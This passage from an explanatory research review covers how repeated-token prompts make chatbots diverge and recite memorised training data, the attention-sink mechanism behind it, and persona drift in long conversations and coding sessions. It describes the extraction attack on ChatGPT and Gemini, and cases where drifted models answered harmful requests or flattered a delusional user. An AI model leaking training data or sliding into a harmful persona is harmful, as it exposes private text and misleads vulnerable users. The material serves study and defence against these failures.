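A filter on prompts doesn't change the model behind it, so Nasr and colleagues write in their revised paper that OpenAI has fixed this particular weakness but that the general problem of divergence remains. All the open models in the paper diverged, though at very different rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro also recited training data, but much less than ChatGPT had. The researchers spent $113 and recovered only 23 passages from it.

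Google now runs a similar test. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on its models, the company sent 3,750 prompts based on 125 one-token characters. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time, and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59%. In many of the other responses, the model refused or misunderstood the request to repeat. Only about 0.2% of the diverged output counted as memorized, and much of that was standard computer code or web text. If the 0.2% refers to whole responses, that is four or five of the roughly 2,200 diverged responses from a Gemini 2.5 model.

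Divergence was still common in 2025, but recitation after it was rare. One likely reason is that the newer models had memorized less of their training data. In a separate test, Google gave each model 50-token extracts from over 700,000 training documents and checked whether it wrote the next 50 tokens. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models did this much less often than earlier Google models, and an automatic scan found no personal information in the text they reproduced. The low recitation rate therefore doesn't show that these models handle a derailed context any better, since they may just have less to recite.

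### How a repeated word passes for the start of a text

Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token acts like an end-of-document marker. During pretraining, developers join many documents into one long text, with a special token between them. The model learns to ignore everything before this token, since the next document is usually about something else. If a repeated word had the same effect, the model would ignore its instructions and begin a new document. In Llama 1 7B, some of the internal signals for a repeated word became very similar to those for the token that marks the beginning of a text. That model also diverged, but it didn't recite training data.

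*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect through the network, mainly in Llama 2 7B, and connects it to attention sinks. These are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little relevant information. The first token of a text is normally a sink. An attention head's weights have to sum to one, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight must go somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place for it. Earlier research had found that models need such a sink to write fluently.

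To create the sink, the network has to identify the first token. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the heads in Llama 2's first attention layer favour tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing else to attend to, so it attends to itself. This gives it a different internal state from every later token, and the difference is so clear that the activity of a single neuron was enough to separate first tokens from all the others.

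Next, a few neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's internal state. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons and found one or two in each of the four models they examined. Attention heads in later layers give a token with such large values much more weight than any ordinary token.

A long run of one word disrupts the first step. At the 500th "poem", a first-layer head would attend to tokens other than "poem", but almost every earlier token is also "poem". It therefore combines hundreds of identical copies, and the result is nearly the same as if the token had attended only to itself. The network then marks the token as a first token, the sink neurons enlarge its state, and later layers give it the attention meant for the real beginning of the text. This also happens to many of the other copies.

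This may also explain why longer words were more stable in the original tests. If a word has two tokens, each always has a different token nearby to attend to, however often the word is repeated. The mechanism doesn't obviously explain why repeated phrases later worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect those networks.

Switching off the sink neurons shrank the unusually large internal states, both for the first token and for the repeated ones. This is good evidence that the same neurons are responsible in both cases.

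### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also proved that the confusion extends beyond Llama 2. Their theorem applies to text that starts with a fixed number of ordinary tokens, such as an instruction, followed by many copies of one token. As the number of copies grows, the internal state of the last copy approaches the state that token would have alone. In the limit, the network can't distinguish the two states.

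This happens because attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the instruction has 10 tokens and a head spreads its attention evenly over the whole text. The instruction contributes half of the average after 10 copies of the word, 9% after 100 copies, and about 1% after 1,000. The rest comes from identical copies, so the average gets closer to the value of a single copy.

Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but the proof needs only a limit on how uneven it can be. With *k* tokens in the instruction and *n* copies of the word, the difference between the two states after one attention step is at most

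2*rk*e^δ / *n*

Here *r* is the length of the longest vector involved, and δ depends on how strongly the network's weights can favour one token over another. Neither changes as the text gets longer, so doubling the number of copies halves the bound. The result extends to a network with many layers because a small enough change in a layer's input changes its output only slightly.

The model predicts the next token from its internal state at the last one. If that state is nearly the same as for a text consisting only of the word "poem", the theorem suggests that the model would continue as it would after a document that opens with "poem". The instruction to repeat would have almost no effect on the prediction, even though it is still in the context window.

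We can't tell from a limit how many repetitions it takes to create a sink in practice. The researchers found that sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words, including "dust" and "bit", didn't create sinks in Llama 2. For those words, the convergence may be too slow to matter at realistic lengths, or something else may prevent it. The other models also have sink neurons, but the way the first layer detects the first token seems to be specific to Llama 2.

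### A repair that keeps the real sink

If false sinks cause divergence, removing them should prevent it. Yona and colleagues changed the network so that only the first token could strongly activate a sink neuron, replacing the neuron's activity at every later position with its value for an ordinary token. This keeps the sink the model needs for fluent writing but prevents new ones from forming later in the text.

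The change had little effect on other abilities. Across five standard benchmarks and three models, scores changed by −1.8 to +1.0 percentage points. The researchers call these differences negligible, which is fair for the two Llama models. But Mistral 7B lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five benchmarks, so the repair may slightly weaken that model.

The evidence that the repair stops divergence is weaker, since it consists of example outputs rather than a success rate over many prompts. The theorem also holds for the repaired network, because its attention layers still average over identical copies. The paper acknowledges that the underlying weakness remains.

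This mechanism explains why a model stops repeating, but not why it would then recite. Yona and colleagues say that the route from attention sinks to leaked training data "remains unclear". Their main example of a leak comes from Pythia 12B, which wrote a short explanation of 3D printing after a repeated word. The explanation resembles a web page in Pythia's training data, but the wording differs, so it wouldn't count as memorized under the 50-token rule. A model could also write such a paragraph from general knowledge.

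### Does high entropy come before recitation?

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that separates recitation from other kinds of divergence. They gave 500 different repetition prompts to Llama 2 70B, a base model. It diverged in 78% of cases and kept repeating in the rest. Most of the diverged responses were meaningless, but one recited the opening of a psalm, "The Lord is my shepherd".

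Entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the model began reciting the psalm. It sometimes rose in the other kinds of response too, but not as far or for as long. Ko and colleagues conclude that a sustained rise is necessary for recitation after divergence but not sufficient, because a highly uncertain model can also write nonsense.

Uncertainty can lead a model to copy a passage exactly, even though an exact copy is about the most predictable text it can write. One possible explanation is that at high entropy the context no longer favours any particular continuation, so the opening words of a well-known passage can be the most likely ones even with a small probability. Once the model has written a few of them, each further word is easy to predict, and the recitation continues. Most continuations don't begin a memorized passage, which would explain why high entropy usually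 leads to nothing recognisable. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The claim that the rise is necessary rests on a single recitation, which can illustrate the pattern but can't show that recitation never happens without the rise. In the paper's results, only one of Llama 2 70B's 500 responses to repetition prompts (0.2%) contained an exact 50-token match. Llama 1 65B, OLMo 7B and the three instruction-tuned models in the study produced none.

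The paper's averages come from two other kinds of prompt. The researchers compared entropy over the five tokens before each recited passage with entropy over the first five tokens of responses that contained no recitation.

| Prompts | Before recited text | Responses without recitation |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 6.64 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Second kind | 7.21 bits | 3.81 bits |

An entropy of 6.64 bits corresponds to about 100 equally likely tokens, and 6.10 bits to about 70, so the first difference is modest. The second is much larger, roughly 150 tokens against 14. But recited passages can begin anywhere in a response, whereas the control values always come from the beginning, and entropy may vary with position for reasons unrelated to recitation. Comparing the same positions in both groups would be fairer.

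An experiment that changed the model's uncertainty provides better evidence than observation alone. Llama 2 70B recited training data in 22.2% of responses to inputs that kept entropy especially high, compared with 10.8% for a less confusing set. Llama 1 65B and OLMo 7B showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that uncertainty contributes to recitation, although the two sets of inputs may have differed in other ways. In the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the rate was only 1.2% for both sets, so post-training largely suppressed the effect.

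### Why missing knowledge wasn't enough

Ivgi and colleagues found no copied training text when models ran out of facts. They suggest that recitation has causes other than missing factual knowledge and is more common when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

The Pythia models can recite training data. Nasr and colleagues found that 0.55% of the tokens Pythia 6.9B generated belonged to copied passages. They measured this over a billion tokens, whereas 95 lists of 25 items contain only about 12,000, assuming about five tokens per item. At the same rate, about 65 of those 12,000 tokens would be copied, enough for one passage of the minimum length. Finding no copied passages in the lists is therefore weak evidence that missing knowledge makes recitation rarer than usual. It is much better evidence that recitation isn't a common response to missing knowledge, since invented and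 repeated answers appeared throughout the same lists.

The difference probably lies in how much the prompt still constrains the output. When a model runs out of Olympic colours, the list format still makes a short colour name likely. The prompt about a made-up manga artist likewise makes a title likely. In both cases the model can easily produce something of the right kind, and a paragraph from a novel would be very unlikely. After hundreds of copies of one word, the text no longer indicates a subject or a format, and if the convergence theorem describes what happens, the original instruction has lost most of its influence too. Almost any document could come next, including one the model has memorized.

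This would make recitation a fallback for a model that has lost its context, not for one that only lacks a fact. Someone who asks an assistant about an obscure researcher is far more likely to get an invented biography than a copied page.

Some recitation isn't a fallback. The instruct model completed 75% of the passages it was shown, but the context made the next words very predictable, so continuing the passage was a sensible response. Base models also recite at a low rate in ordinary writing, so if a diverged assistant returns to its base model's habits, some of its recitation may come from those habits. ChatGPT's rate of about 3% was more than three times that of the instruct model, but the two models had different post-training and prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase came from confusion.

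A model could in principle produce the necessary repetition by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated a single short word, "are", about a thousand times without being asked to. But in all the divergence experiments described here, the researchers supplied or requested the repetition. They didn't measure whether accidental loops ever end in recited text.

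## Does a confused assistant turn back into a base model?

Because post-training turns a base model into an assistant, one might suspect that it changes the model only superficially, and that a confused assistant would go back to plain text continuation.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models typically respond to a question by repeating it, making up more questions, adding background, or answering in a form that few people would find helpful. A confused assistant that had turned back into a base model should behave similarly. It might write the user's next message as well as its own, or its reply might turn into a web page or a list of exam questions. Speaking as another character or no longer refusing harmful requests would be weaker signs, because an assistant playing a role can do both.

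### How much does post-training change?

Lin and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat with its base model. The chat model answered 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. At each token, the researchers gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Many of the others were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the start of an apology. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it grew longer.

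Newer models show a similar pattern. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the method on reasoning and mathematics problems. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, 78.9% of the tokens were still the base model's first choice, and 5.5% were outside its top three.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One training method left the token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and another did so at more than 98%. The changes were largest at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at far more positions, noticeably throughout the response.

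In these comparisons, the base model becomes more like the assistant as the answer goes on, because it is reading an answer that the post-trained model has already begun. After "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is the rest of an assistant's answer, and a base model can write that too. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a chat model gradually turns into its base model as it writes.

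When the Alibaba team replaced a small share of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices, the trained model's performance fell to the base model's level.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that post-trained models responding to harmful requests differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens. Different training can extend this difference further into the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a new training schedule increased the suppression of unsafe text between token positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

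A model may also keep its trained judgement even when the text it writes no longer reflects that judgement. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless content deep into a response. The difference was much clearer when the researchers inserted the special marker that opens the assistant's turn.

### Does strain bring the base model back?

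*Nudging* (2024) found, in three pairs of models, that the less certain the base model was about the next token, the more often the post-trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's. If uncertainty made an assistant revert to its base model, the two should agree more in those places. This is only indirect evidence, because the study measured the base model's uncertainty on ordinary questions, not the assistant's confusion.

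Long inputs also strain models. *LEAPS* (2026) tested whether models could track changing information and learn patterns in long contexts. Performance fell as the contexts got longer, and post-trained models often did worse than the base models they came from. If they had simply turned back into those base models, they should have done about as well. But the test measured accuracy, and a model could return to a base model's style without recovering its abilities.

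Removing the chat format is an easier way to make an assistant behave like a base model. Post-training uses special markers to show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. According to Maxim AI's *Post-Training Doesn't Create Your Model's Character. It Inherits One*, Anthropic found that post-trained models continue text without this format much as pretrained models do. The base model's behaviour is therefore still available, but here the missing format brought it out rather than a hard question. ChatGPT's divergence may be similar, since hundreds of copies of one word can weaken the instructions' influence.

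### The Assistant as one character among many

A model that stops acting like the assistant might instead start acting like someone else. To predict text, a base model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters write. Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) describes post-training as selecting and refining one of these characters, the Assistant. Anthropic doesn't claim the idea is original, since other researchers had discussed it since at least 2022. Anthropic is confident that the account explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete.

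Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a gamer, an oracle and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses. The researchers used another model to judge whether each response expressed the role, and discarded those that didn't.

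For each role, they averaged the network's internal state over all the tokens in the remaining responses. This gave one vector per role. They made another vector from the model's responses as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

axis = average state as the Assistant − average state across the other roles

The dot product of the model's current internal state and the axis then gives the state's position along the axis. A higher value means the state is more like the Assistant's.

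The researchers also used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. The analysis used no labels for which roles were assistant-like, but in all three models the main direction had roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical or unconventional characters at the other. The roles' positions along this direction were very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The normal Assistant was close to one extreme.

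Adding or subtracting the axis during generation changed the model's behaviour. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

These responses look like other characters speaking, not like a document being continued. The axis can't confirm this, because Lu and colleagues built it by comparing the Assistant with other roles and didn't include the kinds of text a base model produces, such as web pages or exam questions. A low position on the axis shows only that the model's state is unlike the Assistant's. Finding out what has replaced the Assistant requires reading the text.

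The Assistant also comes partly from the base model. The researchers took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models write more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. A base model can therefore already write as a helpful person. Post-training seems to make this character the default and add the idea that it is an AI.

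### What makes a model drift

Lu and colleagues next measured persona drift in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. The three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same for each of the three models that played the user.

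Predictions based on the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how that position changed from the model's previous reply (R² of 0.10). The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and less on the model's previous position.

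Ordinary conversation can reverse persona drift, whereas a repetition loop becomes harder to escape with each cycle. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen drifted far from its Assistant persona. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused about half the time, although it had answered all the earlier harmful questions. A long conversation can still cause a model to drift, since each message from the user depends partly on the model's last reply.

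Most of the messages that caused drift were easy to understand. They asked the model to reflect on its own nature, describe what its experience felt like or write in a particular voice, or they revealed that the user was vulnerable. Technical questions and tasks with a clear scope kept the model near the Assistant persona.

Drift can lead to harm. The researchers had Qwen play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked it harmful questions. The further its first reply was from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question. Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply was close to the Assistant. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), because the character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

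### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to keep a model near the Assistant, which they call activation capping. It changes the internal state *h* only when its position on the axis falls below a set minimum:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position, and τ is the minimum position. Suppose *v* has length one and τ is 5. If the current position is 3, the bracket is the smaller of −2 and 0, so the formula adds 2*v* to the state and the position rises to 5. If the position is 8, the bracket is 0 and nothing changes.

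The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions from 912,000 responses in which the models acted as themselves or played a role. This was about the average position for the normal Assistant. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

On 1,100 prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful character, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on four tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so after a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third of them would still produce harmful responses.

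That figure comes from deliberate attacks. The evidence that capping also helps with unintended drift is a few conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it gave more measured answers. In others, the capped model encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people instead of promising to be their only companion.

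Lu and colleagues didn't test frontier or reasoning models, and they turned off Qwen's thinking. A long chain of thought could reduce or increase drift.

### Drift in long coding sessions

People now use coding agents for hours at a time and for far more than 15 turns. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They tested 23 models on the text of one Claude Code session, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

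To avoid disturbing the original session, the researchers copied its context at 12 points and added a personal question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched an assistant's usual manner. For example, an answer that disclaimed any preference could score 3, and one that chose Python could score 0.

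Ding and colleagues define drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Some of the results, averaged over the 12 points, were as follows:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
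| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Seventeen of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor its status as a reasoning model predicted how much it drifted. Ding and colleagues find the lack of drift in Claude Opus 4.1 puzzling, but part of the explanation may be that its score had little room to fall. It scored only 0.88 even after filler, so it was already answering much as the other models did after drifting.

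Drift usually began early, after a single step in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by the 25th in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Later text made little consistent difference, so the drift doesn't seem to build up gradually. Text from unrelated sessions had much the same effect as text from the same session, so the models seem to respond to real coding conversations in general.

The models also showed little sign of confusion. When the researchers asked 22 of them simple factual questions, such as "What is 7 times 8?", 21 scored the same after the session as after filler. The exception, DeepSeek V3, had returned some empty answers for technical reasons. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced very little drift. The models answered in turn and still identified themselves as assistants, but they were more willing to express preferences.

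That change may not be a fault, since a user might well prefer a direct answer to a disclaimer. The scores also depended heavily on which model did the scoring. On the full set of sessions, five judge models gave Claude Sonnet 5 average drifts ranging from −0.12 to 0.17, which differ even in direction. Their rankings of the models by drift were more consistent. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

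The session text also had effects that could be measured without a judge. When asked for one command with no introduction or formatting, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after session text than after filler. One of them was Claude Opus 4.1, whose answers to personal questions hadn't changed, so the two effects can occur separately. Newer models often followed strict formatting instructions nearly every time.

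### Compaction and a single reminder

When a session outgrows the context window, a coding agent shortens the earlier text, a step called compaction. Across 169 compactions, the average drift changed by only −0.03, though compaction might have reset the drift if the accumulated text were the cause. This fits with the drift starting early, since the shortened context is still a coding session and even a few steps of one can be enough to cause drift.

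A short reminder worked much better. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a brief answer. They compared it with other insertions on ten of the sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges of the same structure | 1.90 to 2.16 |
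| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The same instructions, at the start and just before the question | 2.99 |

Even unrelated exchanges raised the score, so part of the effect comes from any fresh, orderly exchange. The rest is less impressive than it looks because the model is told in the reminder that it has no preferences, and answers that deny having preferences score higher. The experiment shows that the model can still follow a clear instruction after a long session, but not that the reminder restores its character more broadly.

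### Why the two studies disagree about coding

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, while Ding and colleagues found a lot. In both studies, coding hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B, which drifted much further in Lu's therapy and philosophy conversations. The studies differ on Qwen 3 32B, which stayed near the Assistant in Lu's coding conversations but drifted in all 57 of Ding's ContextEcho sessions, by an average of 0.47.

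The timing of the measurement probably matters more than length, because ContextEcho often found drift within the first few steps. Lu and colleagues measured the model's internal state while it answered coding questions, which tend to keep it near the Assistant. Ding and colleagues stopped the work and asked about the model's preferences. A coding session could change how a model answers questions about its preferences without changing how it helps with code.

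Who wrote the earlier text may also matter. Qwen wrote its own replies in Lu's conversations, but in ContextEcho it read sessions that other models had written, so it may simply have picked up their way of speaking. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how all 23 models drift when they continue their own sessions.

The two studies may also be measuring different things. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along Lu's Assistant Axis after a coding session, its internal position on the axis recovered, but its score for behaving like an assistant fell by 0.24. However, they steered only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects.

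### What happens when models talk to each other

If a human's messages keep a model near the Assistant, removing the human should show where the model goes on its own. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models. The "attractor states" in the title are states that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

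The researchers converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average vector for the topic. When copies of the same model talked to each other, conversations from different models began in a similar region and then moved apart, each towards an area typical of its model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

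The paper's main measure of how distinct these areas are is weaker than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. Ko and Geiping treat values above one as a sign of separation, and all eight models scored above one. But the average squared distance between two groups of points includes the spread of both, so the value can't be less than one. Two identical groups would score 2, and four of the models scored below that.

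The differences in style are more convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, averaging 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the next highest. When it talked to other models, they began to do the same. It also moved the least towards its partners, covering 27% of the distance to where they would have ended up alone. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 67%.

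Anthropic had reported a more dramatic example in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When it let two copies of the model talk freely, they settled into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols, with a very small vocabulary. *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, opens with a line from one exchange, "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn", followed by spiral emoji.

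Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) suggests that small tendencies build up as two copies of Claude respond to each other. If every reply strengthened a tendency by 5%, it would be more than four times as strong after 30 replies. This resembles self-reinforcement in a repetition loop, except that it affects themes and mood before the exact words. Nobody has shown that this is the cause.

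Later Claude models settled on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%) most often discussed consciousness. Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the speakers were merely performing (about 46%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (about 50%). The Haiku 4.5 result closely matches what Ko and Geiping found for Claude Haiku in debates, although the two tests used different instructions.

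Reversion to a base model doesn't explain these results well. The copies kept answering each other, and models from the same company had different habits. But none of these tests included base models, so the differences could partly come from pretraining.

### Another character or plain text?

Evidence from inside the network can help separate the two possibilities. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-3-4B as it answered normally, wrote a story, or played the role of a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into separate features, and tested what each feature did by strengthening or weakening it.

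Features linked to the Assistant remained active when the model played a role. One feature, which makes the model acknowledge the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role, including a dog. These features were mostly inactive for characters in stories. The model is therefore still partly the Assistant when it plays a role, but mostly not when it writes a character in a story, which is closer to a base model's ordinary output.

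Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active when the model spoke as an immersed character. One was active in 4.3% of normal Assistant samples, compared with 23% when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. The Assistant then sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions, although nobody had asked it to play a role. Gemma did this at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Weakening the features moved Gemma back towards its usual manner.

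In most of these experiments, the model's manner changed even though it understood the request and could answer it. Strong emotion is not confusion, nor is a question about the model's favourite programming language. Confusion can also occur without drift. GPT-5.4-mini added remarks such as "still duplicate" when it kept recommending the same program, and ChatGPT apologised for each wrong seahorse emoji. Both had lost the thread, but they kept attempting the user's task in an assistant's voice.

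The idea that a confused assistant reverts to a base model fits best when the chat format is missing or the context has lost its meaning. It fits ordinary confusion poorly, but the evidence is incomplete. A direct test would give an assistant questions it can't answer and compare its next-token probabilities with those of its base model on the same text. If confusion causes reversion, the two sets of probabilities should be closer on these questions than on similar ones the assistant can answer. The token-by-token studies didn't test this because they used mostly ordinary questions and solvable problems.

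## Why do models fail to recover in long conversations and long tasks?

ContextEcho found that a long coding session can change a model's manner without affecting its answers to simple factual questions. Mistakes do more harm in tasks that build on earlier steps, because the model bases each reply on everything in its context, including its own errors. As the context gets longer, a larger share of it is irrelevant to the next step, and it contains more of the model's errors. The length, the irrelevant material and the errors could each keep a model from recovering, so researchers have tried to vary them separately.

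### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Laban and Hayashi split 600 instructions into small pieces and used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a user who revealed at most one piece per message. The six tasks were writing code, database queries and commands for software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables, and summarising documents.

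On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages than when they came complete in one message. Rewording the instructions as pieces explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their score when they received all the pieces together as a list. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction over just two messages was enough to cause the problem. The scores of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as those of the other models.

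These losses are striking because, on tasks with right or wrong answers, a model given the split version could try again after every message, and one correct attempt counted as success.

One of the maths problems shows how an early answer can cause trouble. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user mentions Jay's sister, how fast he makes snowballs, the target of 60 and finally the melting.

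A model that answers just before the last message will probably divide 60 by 20 and say three hours. After reading about the melting, it should restart the calculation. If it patches the old answer instead, it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

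Laban and Hayashi show an example of this failure in Llama 3.1 8B, which had to calculate a total number of calories. Its first reply described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. The model kept revising these details as real information arrived, and finally gave the calories for one kind of muffin instead of the total.

When a model first tried to answer in the first fifth of a conversation, its average score on the code and maths tasks was 30.9 out of 100. When it waited until the last fifth, the average was 64.4. The models chose when to answer, so differences between the problems could explain part of this gap. But traces of earlier attempts also remained in the final answers. Even correct programs written over a conversation were 27% longer than correct ones written from complete instructions.

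Translation was an exception. When the user sent a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones, so the model usually only has to add to what it has written.

### Ability and reliability

Most of the loss came from models becoming less reliable. Each model attempted every instruction ten times. Laban and Hayashi measured best-case ability as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered best-case ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%.

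These definitions exaggerate the contrast on tasks with right or wrong answers. If a model goes from ten correct runs out of ten to six, its best-case score stays at 100 while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Still, the result shows that the models could often do the task but no longer did it reliably.

Lowering the temperature didn't solve this. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with complete instructions but about 30 points with split ones. Output can still vary slightly at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

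### Newer models still lose accuracy

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models on the same six kinds of task. When the instructions came in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5's by 16.4, GPT-4o's by 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2's by 21.1 and Qwen3-14B's by 22.4. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna when they came in pieces.

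These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study and 19 in the new one, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues used temperature 0. In the new study, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, a real but modest improvement.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss in ten models that could use documents from a search system. They turned 750 questions that each require several facts into conversations. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one, and by 17% without any documents. Unreliability rose by 47%, while the best runs changed relatively little, as in the original study.

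### Do the model's own replies cause the damage?

Laban and Hayashi also tested whether repeating the user's information would help. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
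| One piece per message, then all of them in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

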